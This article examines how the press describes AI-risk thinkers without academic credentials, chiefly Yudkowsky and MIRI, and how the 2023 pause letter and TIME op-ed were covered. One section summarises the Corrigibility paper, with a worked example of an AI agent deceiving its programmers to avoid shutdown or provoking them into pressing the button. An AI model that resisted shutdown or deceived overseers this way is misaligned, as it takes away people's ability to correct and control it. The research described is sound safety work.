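# How the press treats AI risk thinkers without academic credentials

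## Who these thinkers are and what credentials they lack

Some of the most widely reported warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) come from people with no doctorate or university post. The best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher and writer who left school after eighth grade and later co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. He has warned for more than twenty years that machines smarter than people could wipe out humanity. The argument reached a wide audience in 2023, when TIME magazine ran his call to halt the training of large AI systems, and again in September 2025, when he and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a New York Times bestseller.

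A journalist who quotes someone on AI risk has to tell readers, usually in a few words, why that person is worth hearing. A title like "professor of computer science" does this quickly. When the person has no such title, the journalist has to choose another description, which can make the same argument look like a scientist's finding or a crank's hobby. Judging these choices requires knowing what the people have studied and done, because "no credentials" covers several quite different situations.

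### What they claim

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers intend, and the research field that works on it has the same name. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a failure of alignment would cause extinction, and they argue roughly as follows. Intelligence and benevolence are separate traits, so making a system more intelligent does not make it kind. A capable system with almost any goal will find it useful to stay switched on, keep that goal and gather resources, whatever people want. Nobody yet knows how to give such a system safe goals. If a company builds one far more capable than people before anyone solves that problem, people will not be able to regain control.

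Credentialed scientists share a good part of this worry. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 that ranked extinction risk from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it too. Yudkowsky stands out for his confidence. In a 2025 New York Times profile by Kevin Roose, which appeared in India as DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, he put the chance that AI would kill Roose at 99.5 per cent. Roose put the chance of an AI catastrophe at between 5 and 10 per cent. The book also predicts that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

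### Who has which credentials

Formal credentials are degrees, academic posts and peer-reviewed publications, which institutions confer or check. Yudkowsky, born in Chicago in 1979, has no degree and has held no academic post. He left school because of chronic health problems, never attended high school or college, and taught himself computer science. He has a thin peer-reviewed record. He wrote chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008) and, with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for *The Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), and he has co-written several workshop papers. Editors usually check such work more lightly than journals do. His own institute, MIRI, has not settled on a title for him. It called him a "decision theorist" on a 2024 staff page, *Our Team*, and calls him "a founding researcher of the field of AI alignment" in its current biography,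 *Eliezer Yudkowsky*.

Soares's background is far more conventional. He earned a bachelor's degree in computer science and economics from George Washington University in 2011, then worked at Microsoft and as a software engineer at Google before joining MIRI in 2014. He was running it a year later. He has no doctorate, but "Cheating Death in Damascus", a paper on decision theory that he co-wrote, appeared in *The Journal of Philosophy*, a leading academic journal, in 2020.

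Daniel Kokotajlo has a bachelor's degree in philosophy from Notre Dame and a master's from the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, where he began a doctorate. He writes in *Daniel Kokotajlo*, his profile on the forum LessWrong, that he left the doctorate for AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, and then worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk and OpenAI. At OpenAI, from 2022 to 2024, he worked in governance research, which concerns policy more than building models. According to TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo*, he resigned and refused to sign a non-disparagement clause, risking about $2 million in equity. He later confirmed that he had kept the equity. He now leads the AI Futures Project, which published the forecast scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. More recently he co-wrote *AI 2040: Plan A*, a policy plan for delaying superintelligence that he discussed in Lawfare's *Latest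 in Podcasts and Multimedia*.

Connor Leahy's academic record is harder to establish. According to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, he co-founded EleutherAI, which builds and releases language models, led the safety company Conjecture until 2026, and is now US director of the campaign group ControlAI. A conference biography, Imagination in Action's *Connor Leahy*, lists computer science studies at the Technical University of Munich from 2017 to 2020 but no degree. A reporter who concluded from this that he has no degree would be guessing.

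Yudkowsky has no degree. Soares and Kokotajlo have degrees but no doctorate, as does Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, who has a master's in engineering from the University of Guelph. Max Tegmark has a doctorate in physics and is a physics professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He leads the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the March 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI training. Holly Elmore, who runs the American branch of the protest group PauseAI, has a Harvard doctorate in evolutionary biology, as The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy* notes. Some people who give similar warnings have full academic standing in AI. Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on the neural networks behind today's systems. Stuart Russell is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley,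 and co-author of the field's standard textbook.

These differences change what a critic can fairly say. Tegmark's chair in physics is good evidence of his ability in that field but only indirect evidence of his expertise in AI. A critic can fairly call him "not a computer scientist by training", but "no academic credentials" would be false. Academics assessed Kokotajlo's work for several years, though not in machine learning. Anyone who dismisses extinction risk as a worry for dropouts has to explain why Hinton, Bengio and Russell share it. Anyone who cites Hinton in support of Yudkowsky ought to mention that Hinton's public estimates of the danger are much lower than Yudkowsky's.

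The founder's schooling is not typical of the institute. MIRI's 2024 staff page lists Scott Garrabrant, who has a doctorate in mathematics from the University of California, Los Angeles, and Stuart Armstrong, a research associate with a doctorate in mathematics from Oxford. Several colleagues were partway through doctorates. Katja Grace of AI Impacts is listed as "sometimes a PhD student". Russell is among the advisers.

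### Other signs of expertise

Credentials are a convenient sign that somebody knows a subject. Other signs include publications, systems built, recognition by practitioners, years of work and correct predictions. A person can have some of these and lack others.

Publications are the closest substitute for a degree, because strangers can read them, find mistakes and build on them. Building systems teaches things that reading does not. Leahy, who worked as a machine learning engineer, has more of this experience to show than Yudkowsky, whose published work is theory and argument.

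Recognition can reflect influence rather than expertise. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision to start OpenAI", and Roose reports that in 2010 Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, who became their first major investor. This shows that he mattered to the industry, but not that he was right about anything. A better sign of expertise is that Russell and his co-author Peter Norvig discuss Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter in their textbook, because they had to read the argument and find it worth teaching.

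Yudkowsky has indisputably worked on AI risk for years, and he started when almost nobody else was interested, though a long career can also mean a long attachment to one idea. Correct predictions would be the strongest evidence of expertise. They don't need peer review, provided that somebody wrote them down beforehand, clearly enough that they could have been proven wrong.

### What MIRI has produced

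Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, under the name Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It aimed to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. According to MIRI's own history, Yudkowsky concluded that he had been completely wrong about this, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003. From about 2006 to 2012 it mainly built communities, including the rationalist community, a loose movement around Yudkowsky's writings and LessWrong. It made technical research its main work only in 2013, under its present name. MIRI has therefore done "more than two decades of work on AI risk", but a good part of that work was writing, persuading and organising.

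*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), MIRI's best-known paper, is a short paper about how to build a "corrigible" AI system, one that lets its makers correct it or turn it off. MIRI announced it in October 2014 (MIRI, *New paper*, 2014), and a workshop on AI and ethics at a major AI conference accepted it for the following January. Yudkowsky is the third author, and Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, is the fourth. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the paper introduced the term "AI alignment problem".

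In the paper's model, the agent acts, the programmers press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The obvious design scores the agent on its normal task if nobody presses the button, and rewards it for shutting down if somebody does. The size of that reward is hard to choose. Suppose the agent's best plan is worth 100 points if the button isn't pressed, and the chance of a press is 50 per cent. The agent can also deceive the programmers, which cuts the chance of a press to 10 per cent but lowers the plan's value to 90 points. If shutdown earns nothing, honesty is worth 50 points on average and deception 81, so the agent deceives. Now suppose shutdown earns 200 points and the agent can provoke the programmers, which raises the chance of a press to 90 per cent and again lowers the plan's value to 90 points. Leaving the button alone is worth 150 points on average and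 provocation 189, so the agent has an incentive to get itself shut down and may misbehave to do so.

Soares and colleagues prove both results in general form. In this simple model, a shutdown reward equal to the best score available with the button unpressed (100 in the example) removes both incentives. But the paper sets five requirements, including that the agent must not build helpers or successors that ignore the button, and no proposal in it is shown to meet all five. Soares and colleagues call the problem "wide-open".

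Academics outside MIRI still use the workshop paper, whose lead author has a bachelor's degree. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, published in the journal *Philosophical Studies*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down, and answer the objection that such systems would manipulate people into shutting them down. Nayebi (2026), of Carnegie Mellon University, restates the five requirements as the starting definition of a new paper.

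The most searching outside judgement of MIRI's research came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker close to effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good). In 2016 it examined five recent results that MIRI had picked as noteworthy. It drew on four technical advisers, including Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, and commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. They found the work overall "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with one paper a clear exception. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what a bright graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. It gave MIRI $500,000 and decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year.

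This harsh verdict is hard to dismiss because it came from a sympathetic reader, but it is less final than it sounds. The funder wrote that few people were clearly qualified to assess the work, and Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about such questions longest, tended to be the most optimistic about it. A year later, a machine learning researcher whom the field generally regarded as outstanding wrote a very positive review of one of the five results, "logical induction". This is a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* gives that review as a main reason for a new grant of $3.75 million over three years, though the funder's advisers remained sceptical on balance.

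### The turn to the public

MIRI's own assessment soon became more pessimistic than its funder's. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed". During 2023 the institute moved its main effort to policy and public communication, a change it announced in January 2024. In the same period Bourgon became chief executive and Soares moved from executive director to president. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gives two reasons for the change in focus: the institute had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop frontier AI development. MIRI's current research page, *Research*, describes alignment work as a fairly small part of its activities.

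It now produces mostly policy work. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training, ban dangerous research and verify that members comply. They concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. A degree in machine learning would help with only some of this work. The rest is arms control and diplomacy, so it is harder to say which credential they ought to have.

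MIRI considered its own standing when it made the change. The warnings of Hinton and Bengio, which it called pivotal, helped persuade it that the public would listen. Its research manager, Lisa Thiergart, dissented in a footnote, wanting more effort on technical arguments and on building an academic consensus. In its communications strategy of May 2024, MIRI wrote that it did not expect to convince a supermajority of the "bureaucratically-legible 'AI experts'" and did not think it had to. It also rejected advice to be more diplomatic, although Open Philanthropy had complained in 2016 that MIRI's manner often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem. It did want to "diversify the public face of MIRI", if possible with a spokesperson other than Yudkowsky, but his name came first on the cover of the book when it was published sixteen months later.

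## The few words that introduce a source

Reporters who wrote about the book had to introduce its authors in a phrase, or descriptor. Reporters rarely invent descriptors. A descriptor usually starts with the source and changes a little as it passes through a publisher or an editor.

### How a descriptor comes about

Penguin's page for Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes a note about Yudkowsky that uses the same phrase as MIRI's biography, "founding researcher", so the publisher presumably got it from him or his institute. The sales copy above the note is bolder, calling both men "pioneering researchers in the field" when the only field it has mentioned is AI itself. The same sentence misspells Yudkowsky's surname, so perhaps nobody checked it closely.

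Magazines add a similar note when they print an outside contributor. In March 2023 TIME published Yudkowsky's op-ed *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. In the author's note, TIME described him as "a decision theorist from the U.S." who led research at MIRI, and said he had been working on "aligning Artificial General Intelligence since 2001" and was "widely regarded as a founder of the field". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system that could match people at most intellectual work.

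Reporters then had to put TIME's note into their own words. Bhaimiya, in *An AI researcher who has been warning about the technology*, a 2023 article for Business Insider, wrote that Yudkowsky had been working on AGI since 2001. The headline says he has been warning about it "for over 20 years", which fits the 22 years between 2001 and 2023. But TIME's note gave 2001 as the year he started work and didn't mention when he started warning.

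Headlines may describe a source differently from the article, because in many newsrooms an editor writes them. The Decoder's 2025 article *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn* calls Yudkowsky and Soares "researchers" in its headline, but in the text Yudkowsky is a "co-founder" and Soares is "MIRI president." Futurism's story on the TIME op-ed has "AI expert" in its web address.

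In the last stage, outlets copy one another. In 2023, Latin Times introduced Yudkowsky as "an expert in artificial intelligence" and one sentence later as a "decision theorist". It credited the New York Post for part of its account, and, as in Bhaimiya's article, its only quotes from him come from the op-ed. A descriptor can spread through several outlets this way without any reporter asking him what he does.

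### What newsroom rules require

Most American newsrooms follow the stylebook of the Associated Press (AP), a news agency. Elon University's *AP Citation Guide* (2025) summarises its rules on names. Reporters give a person's full name at first mention and the surname afterwards, leave out "Mr." and "Ms." except in quotations, and use titles such as "Dr." only where necessary. According to McIntyre (2022), a veteran copy editor, AP allows "Dr." for people with certain doctorates, including dentists, osteopaths, chiropractors, podiatrists and vets. A doctorate in computer science does not qualify, so AP style does not give Geoffrey Hinton the title. McIntyre questions whether a news agency should decide which degrees are more genuine than others.

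This rule hides whether a source has a doctorate, so readers can't tell "Hinton" from "Yudkowsky" in that respect unless the reporter adds something. If a source's credentials matter to the story, AP style puts the degree in a phrase, and Writing Explained gives the example "who has a doctorate in astronomy". *Academic Credentials*, the University of Houston-Downtown's guide for its student writers, says to mention degrees only to establish academic credentials, and to consider whether those credentials bear on the story. These rules give wording only for degrees that a source has. A reporter who mentions that Yudkowsky left school after eighth grade is making an editorial choice, and would have to defend it by the same test of relevance.

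The rules on a source's standing are looser. AP praises reports whose facts come from "named and authoritative sources", which leaves open what makes a source authoritative. Reuters' *Standards & Values* tells journalists to give as much context and detail about sources as they can, and to state what they don't know. For unnamed sources it adds a more useful list: track record, position and motive. Applying that list to named people too would tell readers more about Yudkowsky than "expert" does. The Online News Association's *Sources* asks for at least a name, a title if there is one, and an affiliation, and warns that a title does not guarantee accurate information.

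The BBC is the most demanding about affiliations. The Campaign for Press and Broadcasting Freedom (North) quotes the guideline the BBC put out for consultation in 2024, under which nobody should assume that contributors are "unbiased or impartial". Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2024) quotes the same guideline as saying that programmes may need to give "appropriate information about affiliations, funding or particular viewpoints" for people from "charities, think-tanks or universities". The published section, the BBC's *Impartiality*, keeps a heading on contributors' affiliations.

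Universities are on that list, so a professor's post does not settle the matter. "President of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute" sounds like the head of a laboratory, but MIRI now campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Under the guideline, a viewer who hears Soares argue for a ban ought to know that this is also his employer's position.

Santa Clara University's (2025) scheme for analysing news stories has separate columns for a source's title ("title of source") and the reason for quoting them ("source justification"). Journalists describing Yudkowsky often try to give both in three words.

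### Fourteen descriptors

The most prominent example of 2026 came from Sen. Bernie Sanders. On 4 February his office announced a trip to meet "AI leaders" in a release titled *Sanders to Meet with AI Leaders in California*. On 4 March he posted a video on X with the message that he had gone to Silicon Valley to question "some of the leading AI experts". Gyges (2026) reproduces the post, with a still of Yudkowsky speaking, in a hostile newsletter, *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*, and introduces Yudkowsky as "a fan fiction author".

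Journalists used other words for the people Sanders had met. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders's New, Necessary, Bold Act* mentions what is apparently the same video, with "officials" from MIRI and a former OpenAI employee. A Washington Post story, which The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), places Jeffrey Ladish in a viral Sanders video and calls him a "former security engineer" at Anthropic. These descriptions are compatible, but only Sanders judged how much the speakers know.

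Other writers introduced the two men by the book or the institute. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* identifies Soares, who was speaking at a San Francisco protest in March 2026, simply as the book's co-author. Kevin Roose's New York Times profile of Yudkowsky ran under the headline *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down*, but its text, as quoted by the blogger Currier, soberly calls him "founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute". The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, describes Yudkowsky as "once an artificial intelligence researcher".

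The descriptors below illustrate the range, but they are not a sample, so their proportions can't be generalized to the press as a whole. "Not beside the name" means that the introduction doesn't mention schooling, even if the rest of the piece does.

| Date | Where | Who | Descriptor | Type | Schooling mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Bloomberg, according to Bhaimiya | Yudkowsky | "AI Doomer" | Stance | Not beside the name |
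| 29 March 2023 | TIME, author's note | Yudkowsky | "decision theorist"; "widely regarded as a founder of the field" | Occupation, standing | Not in the note |
| 2023 | Business Insider | Yudkowsky | "AI researcher" who has warned "for over 20 years" | Occupation, history | No |
| 2023 | Latin Times | Yudkowsky | "an expert in artificial intelligence" | Standing | No |
| 2023 | Futurism, web address | Yudkowsky | "AI expert" | Standing | Not beside the name |
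| 12 September 2025 | The New York Times, headline | Yudkowsky | "A.I.'s Prophet of Doom" | Stance | Yes, in the article |
| 12 September 2025 | The New York Times, text | Yudkowsky | "founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute" | Role | Yes, further down |
| 2025 | The Decoder, headline | Both | "researchers" | Occupation | No |
| 2025 | The Argument | Yudkowsky | "once an artificial intelligence researcher" | Occupation | Not in the main text |
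| For the 2025 book | Penguin, sales copy | Both | "pioneering researchers in the field" | Occupation, standing | No |
| 4 March 2026 | Senator Sanders, post on X | Yudkowsky and others | "some of the leading AI experts" | Standing | Not in the post |
| 2026 | The New Republic | MIRI staff, unnamed | "officials" from MIRI | Role | Not beside the name |
| Spring 2026 | Understanding AI | Soares | "co-author of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" | Role | No |
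| 23 October 2026 | Gyges, newsletter | Yudkowsky | "a fan fiction author" | Occupation | Not beside the name |

Roles are the easiest to check, usually on an organisation's website or a book's cover. Roose's "founder" is slightly off. Yudkowsky had two co-founders, so The Decoder's "co-founder" is right. The New Republic's "officials" is loosely accurate but an odd word for the staff of a small nonprofit, and could make readers think of a government agency. A role also tells readers where somebody works but very little about what they know.

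Claims about a person's history need dated evidence, which here is mostly online. Bhaimiya's 2023 headline said Yudkowsky had been warning about AI for "over 20 years". Two years later, The Argument said he had been arguing the case for "almost two decades". Both can be right only if they measure different things. Perhaps The Argument means the specific thesis that superintelligence would end life on Earth, while Bhaimiya means warnings about AI in general. MIRI turned to alignment around 2003, so counting from then, "over 20 years" was a slight stretch in 2023. Stephen Fry's endorsement on Penguin's page says Yudkowsky and Soares have studied AI "for decades". That is true of Yudkowsky, but Soares joined MIRI in 2014.

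A reporter can test an occupational label by looking for work in that field. "Decision theorist" passes because both men have published on decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose. But no professional body controls the title, and MIRI itself used it for Yudkowsky, so a reporter who repeats it is relaying a self-description, though an accurate one.

"AI researcher" is a much broader term. It can mean someone who trains models, proves theorems about hypothetical agents, or studies the effects of AI on society. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Ladish told an audience in Berkeley he introduces himself to strangers in bars and airports as an AI researcher. The Argument's "once" is useful because it fits MIRI's move from technical research to public persuasion.

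Gyges's description of Yudkowsky as a "fan fiction author" is also accurate, since he wrote a very long and popular Harry Potter novel. But the novel is not why a senator wanted to meet him, and a reader who knew only that about him would be badly informed. The description fails the test of relevance that style guides apply to degrees.

Words about standing, such as "expert", "leading" and "pioneering", are the hardest to check because they leave out who made the judgement. TIME's "widely regarded" has the same fault. A reporter could fix it by naming someone who holds that opinion of Yudkowsky, or by mentioning that the standard AI textbook discusses his work. Without such evidence, one writer can call him an expert while another leaves him out. In March 2026 Sanders counted him among the leading AI experts. In April The Philadelphia Inquirer wrote that "most AI experts in academia and industry"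 see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the species, and contrasted these experts with the movement Yudkowsky inspired. It cited no survey and named no expert for that sentence. Someone who read both couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky is an expert with a minority view or not an expert at all.

"Doomer" and "prophet" describe a stance that readers can confirm from the book's title, but they also add the writer's own mockery or awe. "Who argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone" gives the same information and lets readers form their own attitude. Reuters tells its journalists to keep unattributed opinion out of news stories. Bhaimiya follows that practice by crediting "AI Doomer" to Bloomberg, but departs from it in the sentence before, where the reporter calls Yudkowsky's warnings "bombastic" without attributing the word to anyone.

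### How "the field" changed

TIME's note shows how a fair descriptor can turn into a false one. In its last sentence, TIME wrote that Yudkowsky had been working on aligning AGI since 2001 and that many people regarded him as a founder of "the field". The first half of the sentence makes clear that the field is alignment. That claim is reasonable, since he was already writing about how to make an AI "friendly" in 2001.

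Newser, a site that condenses other outlets' stories, then introduced Yudkowsky as a founder in the field of artificial intelligence. He cannot be one, because John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and their colleagues launched the field in 1956, and he was born in 1979.

The exaggeration could be accidental. The meaning of "the field" depends on the words before it, and a writer shortening the sentence will naturally cut those words first, because "aligning" meant little to most readers in 2023. The writer then has to say which field, and AI is the obvious guess. Penguin's "pioneering researchers in the field" could lead to the same mistake.

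Bhaimiya's article dropped the same word, with a different result. TIME wrote that Yudkowsky had been working on "aligning" AGI since 2001. Business Insider wrote that he had been working on AGI since 2001, which sounds as if he had spent two decades trying to build it. This happens to roughly fit his institute's first years, but he spent the following twenty doing nearly the opposite.

A writer can lose track of the original wording even with it in view. *Crosspost*, a newsletter post by ephektikoi about the op-ed, reproduces TIME's note in full and directly below it calls Yudkowsky "a decision theorist and AI researcher". The note doesn't call him an AI researcher, though that title is defensible.

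These changes matter because they alter which evidence would count against the man. If he is a founder of AI, his lack of a computer science degree looks like a scandal. If he is an early writer on alignment, a subject that had no university departments when he began, the lack of a degree is much less surprising. The inflated description therefore makes him easier to discredit than the accurate one would. "A founder of AI alignment research" is only one word longer than Newser's "a founder of artificial intelligence".

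People with excellent credentials get inflated descriptors too. In April 2026 Sanders held a panel on AI risk at the Capitol with Max Tegmark, the MIT physics professor. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026) calls him "physicist Max Tegmark" in the text, but the headline groups him with the computer scientists. A few days later Bender and Hanna (2026), in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, an episode of their podcast, billed the same panel as featuring the "Future of Life Institute co-founder Max Tegmark and other x-riskers", which labels him by his stance even though he has a doctorate.

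### Critics and executives

Emily Bender and Alex Hanna are among the best-known critics of the idea that AI threatens human survival. On the podcast, Bender introduces herself as a professor of linguistics and Hanna as a director of research. Bender's title is precise, and it also shows that her chair is outside computer science, as Tegmark's is. The headline of Goodman (2026), *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, calls Timnit Gebru, another prominent critic, an "AI Researcher". Business Insider used the same two words for Yudkowsky. Readers could not tell from that label that Gebru has a doctorate from Stanford and a long list of papers on machine learning, while Yudkowsky did not attend high school.

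Bender and Gebru both have doctorates, so reporters have no missing degree to mention. Sam Altman is a better comparison because he left Stanford after about two years without a degree. Cappelletti and Kim (2026), in *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman's private one-hour meeting*, an AP story, introduce him as "OpenAI CEO Sam Altman", and Bhaimiya introduces him as co-founder and chief executive. ThePrint's *Bernie Sanders calls on Altman, Amodei, Zuckerberg to halt AI development* (2026) lists all three men with their companies and doesn't mention their education. Mark Zuckerberg also left university early, while Dario Amodei has a doctorate from Princeton.

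On this evidence, reporters don't single out Yudkowsky's schooling when they introduce him. Among the pieces in the table, only Roose's profile is known to mention it, as part of Yudkowsky's life story. Long profiles of Altman mention Stanford in much the same way. Short introductions therefore give little support to the complaint that journalists hold a missing degree against AI risk thinkers but not against executives, though a handful of examples can't rule it out.

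An executive's title needs no explanation, because readers can see why a story about OpenAI quotes its chief executive. "Founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute" does need explaining, and reporters add "expert", "doomer" or some descriptive detail. The Philadelphia Inquirer introduces Merve Hickok, who worries that the quarrel over AI safety distracts policymakers from civil rights, as president of the Center for AI & Digital Policy. It introduces Daniel Kokotajlo as a former OpenAI employee who has criticised the company, and does not mention his unfinished doctorate. Ladish is introduced with his old job at Anthropic, but also with his inline skates, muscle tank and "mane of golden hair".

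Academic titles can also be uninformative. Understanding AI quotes "UC Berkeley professor Will Fithian" at the same protest as Soares but doesn't mention that Fithian's field is statistics. The word "professor" is accepted without the explanation that "co-founder of a nonprofit" needs.

An executive's role can also make them seem an authority on questions outside it. Bhaimiya's article quotes Altman saying it would be "crazy not to be a little bit afraid" of AI, but that OpenAI is dealing with the problems. Altman knows a good deal about what OpenAI is building because he runs it, but that gives him no special knowledge of whether a superintelligence would obey its makers. He also has a large stake in the answer, and the BBC guideline on affiliations is meant to make such interests clear.

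## How the March 2023 calls to halt AI were reported

Two appeals to stop training the most powerful AI systems appeared on 29 March 2023. One was the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, which two of the field's most eminent professors had helped prepare. The other was Yudkowsky's op-ed in TIME. Reporters covered the two as one story and sometimes confused them, so the coverage is useful for judging how much an author's standing mattered.

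### The pause letter

The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), its staff wrote the letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. The other signatories did not help write the letter and learned of it only when the institute asked them to sign. The pause would have affected the few companies able to train such large models, but not other AI research or existing products.

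News stories began with the famous names. Fortune had Kahn's (2023) *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* online at 6.34 that morning. *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing 'risks to society'*, an early Reuters report by Narayan, Hu and colleagues, opens with Musk and an unnamed group of experts and executives, and mentions the institute only in its third paragraph. Musk had helped to found OpenAI and Wozniak had designed the first Apple computers, but neither was an AI researcher. Bengio had a Turing Award and had advised on the text. Editors presumably chose Musk because readers had heard of him, which is a normal reason for a headline but doesn't help readers judge whether the warning is sound.

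The signatures were also an unreliable basis for news stories. Somebody shared the letter on social media before the embargo ended, and the institute admitted that pranksters or opponents had added the names of people who never signed.

Two days later, Reuters ran the headline *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. "Musk-backed" has some basis, because Musk signed the letter and his foundation is a major donor to the institute. (Reuters first called the foundation the primary donor, then corrected this.) But Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting the letter, and he had to answer the suggestion that Musk wanted to slow down a competitor. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, an assistant professor whose work the letter cited, called it "pretty rich" for Musk to sign a warning about propaganda, given reports that misinformation had risen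 on Twitter since he bought it. Her criticism of Musk may be fair, but it doesn't bear on whether laboratories should pause.

The article also reports criticism of the letter from Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethical scientist at the AI company Hugging Face. She objected that nobody could tell what counted as "more powerful" than GPT-4, and that the letter rested on questionable assumptions and ignored harm that AI was already doing. The Future of Life Institute replied in its FAQ that most researchers accept the amount of computation in a training run as a good proxy for a system's power, so a pause could apply above some threshold. It also said that it cared about present harms.

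The letter cited work by all four critics in the Reuters article. It also cited work by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who defended the letter, though the headline does not indicate this. The article does not mention Bengio or Russell. A reader could easily have concluded that Musk supported the letter and the experts opposed it.

By September the emphasis had changed. The Guardian (2023) introduced Tegmark as "the scientist behind a landmark letter" and mentioned Musk and Wozniak only as examples of its more than 30,000 signatories. Reporters could have written a similar introduction in March, since the institute had issued the letter under its own name.

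### What the op-ed proposed

TIME published Yudkowsky's op-ed at 6.01 p.m. on the day the letter made the news. Yudkowsky recalls in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) that the magazine gave him one day to write it because after that it would no longer be topical.

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that he respected the people who had signed the letter and that a six-month pause would be better than nothing. He had not signed because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He argued that making superhuman AI safe could well take thirty years or more, and that people would not get to learn from a failed first attempt because it would kill them.

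Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Under his proposal, governments would shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and cap the computing power anyone could use to train a system. They would lower the cap over the years as training methods became more efficient. They would also track every GPU sold and make international agreements to keep the work from moving elsewhere. He considered an exemption for AI trained only to solve problems in biology, but he was ready to drop it if it complicated matters.

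In the next sentence, which is the most quoted, Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, governments should fear a shooting conflict less than a violation of the moratorium, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He was asking governments to be ready to strike if an international agreement existed and a country outside it was reported to be building a cluster, not asking anyone to attack the data centres that companies were running in 2023.

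Even with these conditions, the proposal is drastic. Yudkowsky conceded in a note two days later that most treaties bind only their signatories, and that an alliance threatening to attack a country outside the agreement would be doing something extraordinary. He gave Israel's 1981 airstrike on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent. In the op-ed itself he went further. He asked governments to make preventing extinction by AI "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange", and nuclear-armed allies to accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" if that is what it takes to reduce the risk of large training runs.

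### The question at the White House

The op-ed came up at a White House press briefing less than 24 hours after it appeared. *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means 'literally* (Asher, 2023), in The Independent, and Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room With Grilling About Slaughter* both reported that the briefing was on Friday. But the official transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), is dated 30 March, a Thursday.

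Peter Doocy, Fox News's White House correspondent, began with the pause letter. He told Jean-Pierre, President Biden's press secretary, that a thousand of "the world's smartest people" wanted the government to regulate AI, and asked whether it would. She replied that the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, released the previous October, directly addressed several of the challenges in the letter, and that work on a common federal approach was under way. The transcript shows no laughter in this first part of the exchange.

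Doocy then brought up "an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute" who had said that without an indefinite pause on AI development "literally everyone on Earth will die". He asked whether she agreed that this "does not sound good", and people laughed. Jean-Pierre laughed too and complimented him on his delivery. Doocy said it sounded crazy and asked whether it was. She answered that a comprehensive process was in place, and that the White House had seen the letter and understood its authors' concerns. He asked whether Biden was worried that AI could become self-aware, and she said the administration was taking the matter very seriously. After a little more laughter, she thanked him for the drama and took the next question.

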